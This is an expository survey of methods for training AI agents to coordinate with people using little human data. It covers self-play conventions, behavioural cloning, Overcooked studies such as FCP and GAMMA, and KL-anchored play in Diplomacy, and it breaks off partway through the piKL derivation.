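# Using human data sparingly when training AI agents that interact with people

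## Why human data is scarce and why simulation alone falls short

Many AI systems now share roads with human drivers, join people in games, help them write or build things, and answer their complaints. Such a system is an *agent*, a program that repeatedly observes its situation and acts. Its *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Engineers train most policies rather than writing them by hand, and one widely used method is *reinforcement learning*. The agent tries actions, a scoring rule returns a number called the *reward* (for example, plus one for reaching a destination and minus one for a crash), and the training procedure makes the actions that preceded high reward more likely.

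Training by trial and error takes a great many attempts. An untrained policy acts almost at random, so most early attempts fail, and a single score at the end of an attempt gives little information about which of the hundred actions before it mattered. Only an average over very many attempts separates good actions from lucky ones. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, ran 800,000 episodes to train ten agents to cross a simple grid without bumping into each other.

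Agents need a lot of experience to learn realistic tasks. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) trained a driving policy on 20 billion simulated steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 63 years of continuous driving. They used 30 minutes of human driving, or 18,000 steps, which is less than a millionth of the simulated total. Training at this scale is feasible in simulation because current simulators produce between 300,000 and 20 million steps per second on one consumer graphics card. A human driver produces ten steps per second, so collecting human data faster requires more drivers.

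### Three kinds of human data

Human data is everything researchers record from people to train or test an agent: behaviour, judgments, and live sessions with the agent.

Recorded behaviour is a log of what people did while the agent was absent, such as game replays, driving logs or video of someone at work. It is usually the cheapest kind of human data, because people can produce it while doing what they would have done anyway. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes a garment factory whose workers earn an extra 10 yuan an hour for wearing a head-mounted camera at their sewing machines. Robot developers want this footage for training, and it sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. The retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours of it in two years, with up to 600,000 people taking part. At those prices, 63 years of recordings (about 556,000 hours)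 would cost between 56 and 167 million yuan. However, video does not capture force or touch well, as 易 notes, and the people in any recording are responding to whoever was there at the time, not to the agent.

A judgment is a person's verdict on something the agent did: a grade, a correction, or a *comparison*, meaning a choice of the better of two behaviours or answers. The price depends on who is judging. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys willing to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data from professionals, paid out over $2 million a day in May to more than 30,000 contractors active each week, according to Brazeal and Shimozawa's *When you go from $2 million a month* (2026). By August it was paying more than $4 million a day, according to The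 Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). This money can buy rather little information per answer, because a choice between two options carries at most one bit, regardless of how long it takes to make.

Only live sessions, in which a person and the agent act together, show how people respond to that particular agent. They are also the hardest kind of data to collect in bulk, because someone has to be present and the session runs at human speed. Once training has changed the policy, old sessions show how people reacted to an earlier version of the agent. Live sessions have no market rate comparable to the price of an hour of video. The participant's wage is the minimum cost, and recruitment, supervision and equipment add to it. The agent is also a poor partner early in training, which would be dangerous in a car.

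### Two people in a corridor

*Self-play* avoids the expense of using people by training an agent in simulation against or alongside copies of itself, which improve as it does. This is enough for some games. Lerer and Peysakhovich explain that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as Go, any policy that self-play converges to is one no opponent can exploit. It therefore does not matter whether the opponent plays like a human.

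There is no such guarantee for cooperation, as a very small game shows. Two people walk towards each other in a narrow corridor, and each steps to their own right or left. If both choose right or both choose left, they pass and score 1. Otherwise, they end up face to face and score 0.

| | Partner steps right | Partner steps left |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent steps right** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent steps left** | 0 | 1 |

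Suppose an agent trains with a copy of itself, and each steps right with probability p. Their expected score is p² + (1 − p)². An untrained policy has p = 0.5 and scores 0.5. If chance pushes p up to 0.55, stepping right earns 0.55 on average and stepping left only 0.45, so training raises p further. This makes stepping right better still, and the process continues until both copies always step right and get a perfect score of 1. If chance pushes p down to 0.45 instead, both copies end up always stepping left and also score 1.

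Each outcome is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if all parties follow it. In each, the agent's policy is a *best response* to its partner's, meaning it scores highest with that partner. Both outcomes get the same training score.

People, though, already have conventions about which side to pass on, and these vary by country. In *Crowd behaviour during high-stress evacuations in an immersive virtual environment* (Moussaïd, Kapadia and colleagues, 2016), pairs of participants in Switzerland avoided each other in a virtual corridor and passed on the right in more than 95% of trials. This replicated an earlier real-life experiment in France, where 81% of the subjects went right. *A Microscopic “Social Norm” Model*, a study of pedestrian flows in Japan, found people keeping to the left of corridors.

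If people step right with the probability given by the French figure, an agent that happened to learn to go right in training scores 0.81, while one that learned to go left scores 0.19, even though both had perfect records in simulation. In Japan, the agent that goes left would score higher. The toy game exaggerates the harm for real walkers, who can hesitate and sidestep, but two cars approaching each other at speed have much less room to adjust.

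Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same split in their grid of ten agents, where reaching a goal earned 1 point and hitting another agent cost 5. They repeated the training 20 times. All the agents ended up driving on the left in some runs and on the right in the others. An agent moved into a population that drove on the opposite side scored worse than it had in its original population.

Some games have far more than two equally good conventions. In a second game, a speaker had to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using any of 20 meaningless symbols. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, all equally good, and two agents that had trained separately could not understand each other. Running self-play again is unlikely to produce the partner's language.

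Self-play sometimes fails to find the human way of doing things, even over many attempts. In a third game, two agents could either gather plants safely on their own for 1 point each or step on a stag at the same moment for 5 points each. Hunting is worthwhile only if the partner hunts too, and early in training no partner does so reliably. Ordinary self-play did not learn joint hunting in any run, so its agents were useless to a partner who hunted.

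A reward that leaves things out makes the set of possible conventions even larger. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that an agent told only to reach its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse or sideways. Self-play agents also usually don't adjust when they meet someone who acts differently. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that keep following the convention from training while the human tries something else.

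### Copying people from too little data

The opposite approach is to drop the reward and imitate people. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the actions people took in recorded data, given what they could observe at the time. If the people in the data step right, the policy will too, without anyone having to specify the convention.

Predicting people is related to playing well with them, but even a flawless clone of human behavior is not the ideal partner. In the French corridor, the clone would step right 81% of the time, as people do, and would pass a person cleanly in 0.81² + 0.19², or about 69%, of encounters. The best response is to always step right, which would lead to a clean pass 81% of the time.

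The larger problem is that a clone trained on little data makes mistakes that compound. Careful drivers seldom stray towards the kerb, so their logs contain few examples of steering back from it. A clone that strays slightly meets an observation unlike those in its data, chooses a worse action, and strays further. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the usual form of the bound, in which a clone that errs with probability ε in the situations people visited can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. This is because the first mistake has a probability of at most about ε at each of the T steps, and it can spoil all the steps that follow, of which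 there are at most T.

If errors did not compound, a clone that errs once in a thousand steps would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a 100-step task. In the worst case, where the clone never recovers from its first mistake and errs at every later step, the average is about 4.9. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises that worst-case average to about 18.8, nearly four times as many.

The driving clones that Cornelisse and colleagues tested show a similar gap between prediction and performance, with a few points of accuracy accompanying a very large difference in driving success. On recorded drives it had not seen, a clone trained on 30 minutes of human driving came within five notches of the human's action, on a fine scale of possible movements, 87% of the time. When the same clone had to drive in scenes based on nine-second recordings, it reached its goal without hitting anything or leaving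 the road in only 37% of cases among replayed human traffic, and in 28% among copies of itself. A clone trained on 30 hours of driving came within five notches 95% of the time and succeeded in about two thirds of scenes. Compounding errors don't explain the whole gap, since the 30-minute clone matched the human's action exactly only 36% of the time and was a rough copy from the start.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also proposed a remedy called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"). In each round, the clone acts, an expert supplies the right action for each situation the clone got into, and the researchers add these examples to the data and retrain the clone. The data then includes examples of how to recover from the clone's own mistakes. The bound falls from T²ε to about uTε, where u is the largest loss one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. *Revisiting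 Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still calls DAgger a standard method. But it needs an expert on call in every round of training, which is the expensive access that cloning was supposed to avoid.

Researchers dispute whether cloning is as fragile as the T² bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that task length drops out of the bound if the clone trains by raising the probability it gives to the recorded actions (the "log loss"), its network can represent the expert's policy, and it uses the same network at every step. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the shortfall is then at most on the order of R·log|Π|/n, where R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of recordings. This corrects the older picture, but it is less reassuring where human data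 is scarce, because a small n weakens the guarantee for tasks of any length. People also vary in what they do in the same situation. For such experts, Foster and colleagues prove that the shortfall must in general grow quadratically with task length when the total reward can rise with length, though the growth becomes linear if single mistakes are easy to recover from.

With continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel, the worst case is more severe. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a physical system that is stable by itself. It also finds that expert data with good coverage of possible situations avoids the problem. Half an hour of recordings is unlikely to provide that coverage.

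### Choosing a convention with a little data

Self-play can give an agent almost any amount of skill but may teach it the wrong convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich corrected for this with a small recording, which shows the right convention but has too little data to teach the skill. They added a term to the self-play reward that grew as the policy gave higher probability to a few recorded actions. In the traffic game, 20 observations, two for each of the ten agents, were enough to steer training to the side of the road that the agent's future partners used. A policy trained only to imitate the same 20 observations drove badly. Learning to drive takes a lot of information, but an agent that can learn to drive on either side in simulation needs only one bit to choose between them.

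That experiment involved no people, and the observations came from other trained agents. The method also assumes that future partners already share a stable convention, but human groups do so only roughly. For example, 19% of the French walkers did not go right.

Another way to exert the same pull is to build an *anchor policy*, a fixed policy learned from human data, and to charge the agent for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the *KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), which expresses how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

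D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · ln( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum runs over all actions a. The result is zero if P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the anchor Q describes the French walkers, who step right with probability 0.81 and left with probability 0.19. An agent that tosses a coin has a divergence of 0.5·ln(0.5/0.81) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.19) = −0.24 + 0.48, or 0.24. An agent that always steps right has a divergence of ln(1/0.81) = 0.21, and one that always steps left has ln(1/0.19) = 1.66. The order of P and Q matters. If they were swapped, an agent that never steps right would have an infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to something people do.

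Subtracting a tenth of the divergence from the score in the corridor game breaks the tie, because always stepping right in self-play is then worth 1 − 0.021 = 0.979 and always stepping left is worth 1 − 0.166 = 0.834. An untrained agent with p = 0.5 earns the same reward on either side, so the penalty alone determines the initial direction of training, which is toward the right. Stepping left is still a stable convention, though. If both copies have already settled on it, one that switches alone loses a full point of reward to reduce its penalty by 0.145.

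## Overcooked: combining a few dozen human games with simulated partners

Overcooked is a video game in which players share a kitchen and cook against the clock. Researchers use a simplified two-player version to measure how well an agent works with a partner it has never played with, an ability they call *zero-shot coordination*. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that more than 700 papers on the subject have used the game.

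This version of Overcooked comes from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019). At each time step, a cook moves one square, waits, or "interacts" with whatever is in front of them to pick up or put down an item. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns both players 20 points, so they have no reason to compete.

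There are five kitchens. In Coordination Ring, the cooks share a narrow loop and block each other unless both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, so the kitchen has two conventions, like the corridor game. Counter Circuit is a loop around a long counter. A cook can carry onions all the way round, but passing them over the counter to the other cook is quicker. Forced Coordination puts the cooks in separate rooms, and neither can make and serve a soup alone. The other two are Cramped Room, where the cooks collide easily, and Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook is better placed for a different part of the work.

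### A best response to a human clone

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, or roughly 18,000 time steps. They divided the recordings in two and fitted a clone to each half. They used one clone as a training partner and the other as a *human proxy*, a stand-in for people when testing the finished agents.

Because the clones had so little data to learn from, Carroll and colleagues gave them a short handmade description of the game instead of the full grid, and added a rule that made a clone move at random if it got stuck. Most of the clones then played about as well as an average person in three kitchens, but did much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

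The agent learned by reinforcement learning, with the clone as the other cook. Training worked best when the agent began in self-play, partnered with a copy of itself, and the clone gradually replaced that copy. The result is an approximate best response to the clone.

Carroll and colleagues compared this agent with one trained by self-play and one from a small population of agents that trained together. Both did very well with partners like themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even the clone, and the best response beat them. The team then recruited 60 people online, each of whom played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The best response outscored both other agents in three kitchens and was about level with the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, though smaller than with the proxy.

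In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually relied on traffic going in one direction, and kept walking into people who went the other way until the people gave in. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots and would wait beside it for a soup while the person was filling the other, whereas the best response used both pots.

Carroll and colleagues raised another possible explanation for these results. A clone acts more erratically than a self-play agent, so training with one takes the agent through a wider range of situations. That variety may have helped the agent, whether or not the clone resembled a person. They thought this unlikely, but suggested testing it by training one agent in many different kitchens to see whether self-play catches up.

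### Fictitious Co-Play

If variety is what matters, simulation can supply it without any recordings. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried this with a method they named Fictitious Co-Play, or FCP:

1. Train 32 agents separately, each in self-play. They differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights of the network. Because they never meet, they can settle on different conventions.
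2. Save copies of each agent during training and keep three: the untrained agent, the copy that scored closest to half of the final score, and the finished agent. This gives 96 partners, ranging from useless to expert, and the weaker ones cost nothing extra to train.
3. Freeze all 96, so that they stop learning.
4. Train a new agent with a partner drawn at random from the 96 for each game.

The new agent is a best response to the whole set. If the partners kept learning, they could adapt to the agent and drift towards one shared convention. Since they are frozen, the agent has to adapt to them. Adapting would be impossible in the one-step corridor game, because an agent whose partners step right half the time and left half the time scores 0.5 whatever it does. A game of Overcooked lasts for hundreds of steps, so an agent with some memory can watch what its partner does early on and adapt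 to it.

FCP replaces human time with a lot of computation. Each agent trained for a billion steps. At five steps per second, the speed used in the human study, the 33 training runs amount to about 209 years of play.

Training with weaker partners helped the FCP agent a great deal. With a human proxy, the agent's team delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but this fell to 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained partners from training. With a partner that acted at random, the average fell from 8.6 to 1.0. The number of self-play agents used in training mattered less. With the proxy, the team averaged 8.4 soups when there were 4 of these agents, 10.6 when there were 32, and 10.8 when there were 128.

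Strouse and colleagues then paid 114 people to each play 20 one-minute games with a random sequence of agents. Teams with the FCP agent delivered more soups on average than teams with an agent trained by self-play, in a population that trained together, or with a human clone (p < 0.001 for each). FCP did at least as well as the others in every kitchen. People preferred it to all three, though the preference over the clone-trained agent was barely significant (p = 0.047).

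This was good evidence that an agent can learn to work with people without training on human data. However, the clone in this comparison was trained on very little. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and fitted the clone to half of them, while Carroll and colleagues had used half of about 16. Strouse and colleagues also used human data to develop FCP. They fitted the human proxy to the other half of their recordings and used its scores to help decide which agents to test in the human study and how many self-play agents to use. The human study took 59 hours of people's time, far more than the recordings, and cost about $1,200 in participant payments.

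### Biased partners and better clones

FCP's partners differ in skill and convention, but they all learned from the same reward, and people may have habits that the score does not reward. A method called Hidden-utility Self-Play accounts for these habits by giving simulated partners hidden reward functions that represent human biases, as Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026) explain in *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration*. For example, a partner might earn a small bonus for every onion it leaves on the counter, and so leave onions there whether or not this helps. An agent that trains with many such partners has to learn to work around their habits.

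Another refinement is to start the clone from the weights of a competent self-play agent, as Yang, Carroll and Dragan do in *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022). An untrained network would have to learn from the recordings both how to cook and how people cook. The self-play agent can already cook, so the human data only has to teach it where people depart from efficient play.

Yang and colleagues tested this with one game in each of 40 kitchens, training on half of them. An ordinary clone never delivered a soup in kitchens it had not seen. A clone that started from the self-play agent did, and its scores were much closer to the copied player's. Yet the two clones predicted that player's actions about equally well. More than half of the actions were "wait", and the ordinary clone got much of its accuracy by predicting "wait" too often.

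Agents trained as best responses to the improved clones had the highest scores in almost all the test kitchens, sometimes by small margins. The best response to the ordinary clone did worse than plain self-play, so a bad human model can be worse than none. However, the "human" in these tests was a program with some settings fitted to human games, so the method's value with real players remains unproven.

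### GAMMA: learning a space of partners

No list of partners can cover every style of play in a complicated game. Liang and colleagues developed GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation) to produce new partners on demand. It learns from recorded games, which can come from people, simulated agents or both.

GAMMA uses a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks trained together. The *encoder* takes a record τ of a game and summarises one player's style as a *latent variable* z, a list of 16 numbers. The numbers have no meanings set in advance, but they may end up reflecting skill, speed, or a preference for one route. The *decoder* takes z, together with what the player has seen and done so far, and gives a probability for each possible next action. The decoder with z held fixed is a complete policy, so it can play a whole game as a simulated partner.

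This addresses a weakness of ordinary clones. Suppose half of the recorded players circle the kitchen clockwise and half anticlockwise. A clone with no information about style gives each direction a probability of one half, so it may keep switching direction, which no player did. A decoder can consistently go clockwise for one value of z and anticlockwise for another.

Training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible:

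L = E[ Σₜ ln p(aₜ | z, τ₀…ₜ₋₁) − β · D( q(z|τ) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

Here p is the decoder and q is the encoder, which returns a probability distribution over z rather than a single value. E is an average over recorded games and over values of z drawn from q. The first term grows as the decoder gives higher probability to the actions aₜ that the player actually took. The second term is a penalty, weighted by β, on the KL divergence D of the encoder's output from N(0, I), a standard bell curve in each of the 16 dimensions. (Liang and colleagues print this term with a plus sign, evidently by mistake. Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, use the same model and print the minus.)

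For one of the 16 numbers, if the encoder returns a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation s, the divergence is

D = ½ (m² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

If the encoder returns m = 0 and s = 1 for every game, the divergence is zero, but z contains no information about the player. If it returns m = 2 and s = 0.5, the divergence is ½ (4 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39) = 2.32. The encoder therefore learns to record information about a player only when the improvement in the predictions outweighs the added penalty. The penalty also keeps the codes for different games close together around zero. As a result, a value of z drawn at random from N(0, I) is likely to decode into a sensible partner, which may combine the styles of several recorded players.

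Recordings of simulated agents are plentiful. Liang and colleagues generated 100,000 games from each population and fitted the autoencoder to 70% of them. They then trained the final agent, which they call the Cooperator, for 100 million steps. Each game paired it with a new partner, created by drawing a new z. The Cooperator did not see z, so, like the FCP agent, it had to work out how to play with each partner from the partner's behaviour.

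### Adding a few dozen human games

GAMMA uses human data in two ways. In the simpler one, Liang and colleagues run the human games through the encoder, average the resulting codes to get a point z̄, and draw training partners from N(z̄, I) instead of N(0, I). The Cooperator then trains mainly with partners whose style resembles that of people. This takes little data because the decoder has already learned how to play from the simulated games, and the human games are needed only to estimate the 16 numbers that make up z̄.

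Liang and colleagues also used the human games to *fine-tune* the autoencoder, which means continuing its training on them. This carries more risk, because a large network can memorise a small set of games. In an early test with people, an agent from a fully fine-tuned model scored 92 in Counter Circuit but only 34 in a harder kitchen. When they fine-tuned only the decoder, the scores were 83 and 104. They used the decoder-only version in their main study, and later found that a larger β mostly fixed the problem with full fine-tuning.

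Liang and colleagues report using 20 to 50 human games per kitchen, but their exact counts conflict. One appendix lists 15 long games for Counter Circuit and 38 short ones for the harder kitchen, while another lists 37 and 11. By the first count, the recordings total 18,000 and about 15,000 steps, which is at most an hour of play per kitchen at five steps per second.

### The study with 80 people

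The harder kitchen, Multi-strategy Counter, has the same layout as Counter Circuit but offers both onions and tomatoes. The players have to agree on a recipe as well as a route, and one wrong ingredient can ruin the dish. Liang and colleagues recruited 80 people who were not in the training data. They played one-minute games in these two kitchens with nine agents in random order. About half described themselves as novices at Overcooked.

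Besides FCP, the study included two ways to build a simulated population. Maximum Entropy Population (MEP) gives agents a bonus for behaving differently from one another. CoMeDi trains agents to score badly with each other's conventions, with a safeguard against sabotage. The table gives the average score of the human-agent teams. "Direct" means that the agent trained with the simulated agents themselves or, in the fourth row, with an ordinary human clone.

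| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy Counter, direct | Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP population | 26.2 | 57.9 | 34.4 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 72.2 | 27.1 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 81.1 | 64.0 | 88.3 |
| Human games | 53.5 | 59.7 | 85.3 | 77.5 |
| MEP population and human games | – | 91.1 | – | 93.1 |

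GAMMA raised the average score for every simulated population in both kitchens. It raised the score of the best population, MEP, by 38% in the harder kitchen, from 64 to 88. MEP's smaller gain in the other kitchen, Counter Circuit, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). With human games alone, GAMMA's score rose in one kitchen and fell in the other, which suggests that a few dozen games are too few to train the autoencoder from scratch.

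The version that combined simulated and human games had the highest score in both kitchens. In Counter Circuit, it scored 20% higher than the strongest baseline, MEP. In Multi-strategy Counter, the harder kitchen, it scored 9% higher than the strongest baseline, an agent trained with a human clone, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.43). These leads, based on the scores Liang and colleagues report, are smaller than the 60% and 43% they claim over the most competitive baselines. The 60% matches the lead over CoMeDi, a weaker baseline than MEP in Counter Circuit.

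The clearest evidence of the human games' value is a comparison with GAMMA trained on the MEP population alone. Adding the human games raised the score by 10 points in Counter Circuit and by 4.8 in the harder kitchen. Judging by the published standard errors, the gain in Counter Circuit is probably real, but the gain in the harder kitchen is about the size of its standard error, roughly 4 points. The comparison is also imperfect because the human games changed both the choice of partners and the decoder, and the study did not test these changes separately with people.

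CoMeDi's results in the harder kitchen show how the method can fail when the population is too narrow. If one cook is making onion soup and the other tomato soup, they can leave a pot in a state that neither can fix. CoMeDi's safeguard discourages having both kinds of cook in one population, and its agents never learned to use tomatoes. The autoencoder's 100,000 training games therefore included no tomato soup. The autoencoder can blend the styles in its training games, but it had no examples of a tomato cook, and generating more games from the same population would not have supplied any. The resulting agent scored only 35 with people.

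### Why the 2021 and 2024 studies disagree

Strouse and colleagues had found that agents trained with a simulated population did better than agents trained with a human clone. Liang and colleagues found the opposite in the harder kitchen, where the agent trained with a clone scored 85 and the best agent trained directly with a simulated population scored 64. In their earlier round of tests with people, the clone-trained agent was also well ahead of FCP and CoMeDi in that kitchen, though that round did not include MEP.

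Part of the difference comes from how the two teams set up the methods. Liang and colleagues built their FCP population from 8 self-play agents instead of 32. That probably weakened it, but in the 2021 tests with a human proxy, going from 32 agents to 8 lowered scores by only about 14%. The smaller population is therefore unlikely to explain why FCP scored half as much as the clone-trained agent in Counter Circuit and less than half as much in the harder kitchen. The 2021 clone also had fewer games to learn from, and it played poorly in Counter Circuit.

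The task probably matters more. The 2021 result was an average over five kitchens with one recipe, and most of those kitchens were simpler than Counter Circuit. A simple kitchen allows few sensible ways to play, and 32 independently trained agents may well find most of the ones people use. Having two recipes and a choice between passing and carrying ingredients allows many more. Nothing in self-play training favors the ones people prefer, whereas even a rough clone is trained on examples of them. Strouse and colleagues had warned that FCP might need an unrealistically large population in more complex games.

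The studies partly agree. In Counter Circuit, MEP and CoMeDi, which use no human data, both beat the clone-trained agent in 2024. A simulated population can be enough if it happens to include the ways people play, but developers cannot tell whether it does without testing the agent with people or comparing the population with recordings of human play.

### Why scores against a human proxy mislead

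Testing with people is slow, so most of these studies first rank their agents with a human proxy. This unfairly favours agents that trained with a clone. The clone and the proxy usually have the same design and are trained on two halves of the same recordings, so they are likely to share mistakes as well as human habits. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent manoeuvres that raise the score only because the clone errs in a predictable way. Yang and colleagues note that this training also leads to situations that seldom arise between two people, where the clone has the least data and is most often wrong. The manoeuvres may still work on the proxy, but they will fail with a person who does not make the same mistakes.

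Liang and colleagues saw this in their results. The human-adapted version of GAMMA had no great advantage over the clone-trained agent when playing with a proxy, but with people in Counter Circuit it scored 91 to the clone-trained agent's 54. They had expected the proxy to favour agents trained with clones, and excluded those agents from their main simulated comparison.

A proxy can also underestimate how well an agent will do with people, because the proxy does not learn. Carroll and colleagues saw people work out during a game how to get an inflexible self-play agent to cooperate. They suspected that this was why the clone-trained agent's lead over the self-play agent was smaller with people than with the proxy. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people's scores rose as they played more rounds.

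Even scores with real people can hide problems, because a good player can make up for a bad agent by doing most of the work, so the later studies also ask people what they thought of the agent. In the harder kitchen, people rated GAMMA trained on human games more highly than the agent trained with a human clone, although GAMMA's average score was lower.

### Work since 2025

Carroll and colleagues left open whether agents fail with people because they misread their partners or because they meet unfamiliar situations. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) concluded that failures with new partners in the original game come largely from unfamiliar situations. They therefore consider the game unsuitable as a test of coordination, and designed a successor in which experience of every situation is not enough to coordinate with a new partner. If they are right, some of the gains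 from FCP and GAMMA may come more from wider experience of the game than from a better understanding of people.

The test that Carroll and colleagues had proposed partly supports this view. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work by Jha and others showed that self-play across many computer-generated kitchens produced agents that cooperated well with people. However, such agents can still form conventions of their own. In a simpler game where two players had to meet at one of two goals, Zhang and colleagues found that an agent of this kind scored about half as much as their own agent when both the partner and the goal locations were new.

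Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, varies both the kitchens and the partners. It builds an FCP-style population in which each agent has trained across many kitchens, then trains a new agent with that population. The new agent also learns to predict what will happen next in the game, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner. Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. It scored highest of six methods, although it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the others had. The comparison did not include GAMMA.

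Chaudhary and colleagues built on GAMMA. Drawing z at random wastes training time on partners that the agent can already handle, so they trained a second network to pick values of z that give the agent trouble. The network looks for high *regret*, which is the score a partner gets with a copy of itself minus the score it gets with the agent. Searching only for low scores would turn up partners that play badly with everyone, but these have little regret because both of their scores are low. The decoder stays frozen, so the search can choose among cooperative partners but cannot create ones that sabotage the agent. In live games with people, the resulting agent outperformed five other methods, including GAMMA.

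*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses a similar autoencoder during play as well as in training. Its method, TALENTS, sorts the codes into K clusters, each representing a style of partner, and trains the agent to respond to each one. During a game it keeps a weight for every cluster, and raises the weights of those that predicted the partner's last action well. After each update it takes a small share α of the total weight and divides it equally among the clusters:

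new weight = (1 − α) · updated weight + α / K

No weight can then fall below α/K. With five clusters and α = 0.05, the minimum is 0.01, so if the partner changes strategy halfway through, the agent can soon recognise a style it had ruled out. In a test with 119 people in a modified game with time limits on orders, TALENTS scored significantly higher than GAMMA and than a plain best response to the simulated population. But in games with simulated partners, the plain best response beat both in a Forced Coordination kitchen. The researchers suspect that TALENTS and GAMMA had spent too much of their training there with inept partners, who gave them few chances to complete a dish.

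All of these methods train the agent with partners that do not adapt to it, whereas people adapt to the agent while it adapts to them. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, address this by training in stages. They first write simple partners by hand, then train a set of agents that adapt to those partners, freeze them, and train the final agent with them. The intermediate agents learn to wait and see which recipe their partner chooses, so the final agent learns to take the lead, which an agent has little incentive to learn from partners that do not adapt. In a small test with 25 people, 80% of the final agent's episodes ended in a delivery, against 52% for the strongest alternative (p = 0.024).

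*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) describes tests with human proxies and 40 people. In other recent work, Ahmad and colleagues tested their method only with simulated partners and human proxies.

Like TALENTS, the agents that Zhang, Chaudhary, Biswas and their colleagues built trained on no human games. People took part only in the final tests, so we don't yet know whether an hour of recorded human games would improve these newer agents as it improved GAMMA in Counter Circuit.

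## Diplomacy and Hanabi: keeping self-play close to human play

The Overcooked methods prepare an agent for people by changing the partners it trains with, whereas an anchor policy acts on the agent itself. Much of the work on anchors comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and need help from rivals to do well.

The map has 75 locations, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player wins by controlling 18 centres. On each turn, all players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move, carry another unit across water, or *support* a nearby unit's move or defence, even if that unit belongs to another player. Each unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player often has more than 10²⁰ combinations to choose from. If nobody wins, the players divide the points in proportion to the square of the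 number of centres each holds. Seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages, so they can propose an alliance only through their orders.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play alone. In a two-player version of the game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, DORA took 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. With seven players, its results depended on the other players. One DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built from human games, scored 11%, less than an equal share. One SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

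DORA had become very good at playing with other DORAs, but only those from the same training run. When Bakhtin and colleagues repeated the training with a different random seed, an agent from either run scored between 3% and 8% among six from the other. They attribute the low scores to moves that need two players. Suppose two neighbours would both gain by attacking a third. Either can attack while the other supports, but the support has no effect unless it exactly matches the attacker's order. Each way of dividing these roles is a convention, and a newcomer who has learned a different one wastes orders.

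Starting self-play from networks trained on human games helped a lot. The best agent trained this way scored 36% against six SearchBots. The approach worked best when Bakhtin and colleagues froze the human-trained network that proposed moves and stopped training early, which suggests that longer training eroded what the agent had learned from people.

### The formula for piKL

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, proposed a method called piKL that charges the agent for leaving human play every time it chooses a move. It needs a human clone τ as the anchor and an estimate Q(a) of the score that each action a will lead to. (Q is a value here, not a probability distribution as in the definition of KL divergence.) The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

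Σₐ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·D(π‖τ)

The first term is the expected score, and λ sets the price of each unit of divergence.

This problem has an exact solution. Give each action the weight τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), let Z be the sum of these weights, and let π\*(a) be each action's share of the sum. Substituting π\* into the expression above and rearranging turns it into

λ·ln Z − λ·D(π‖π\*)

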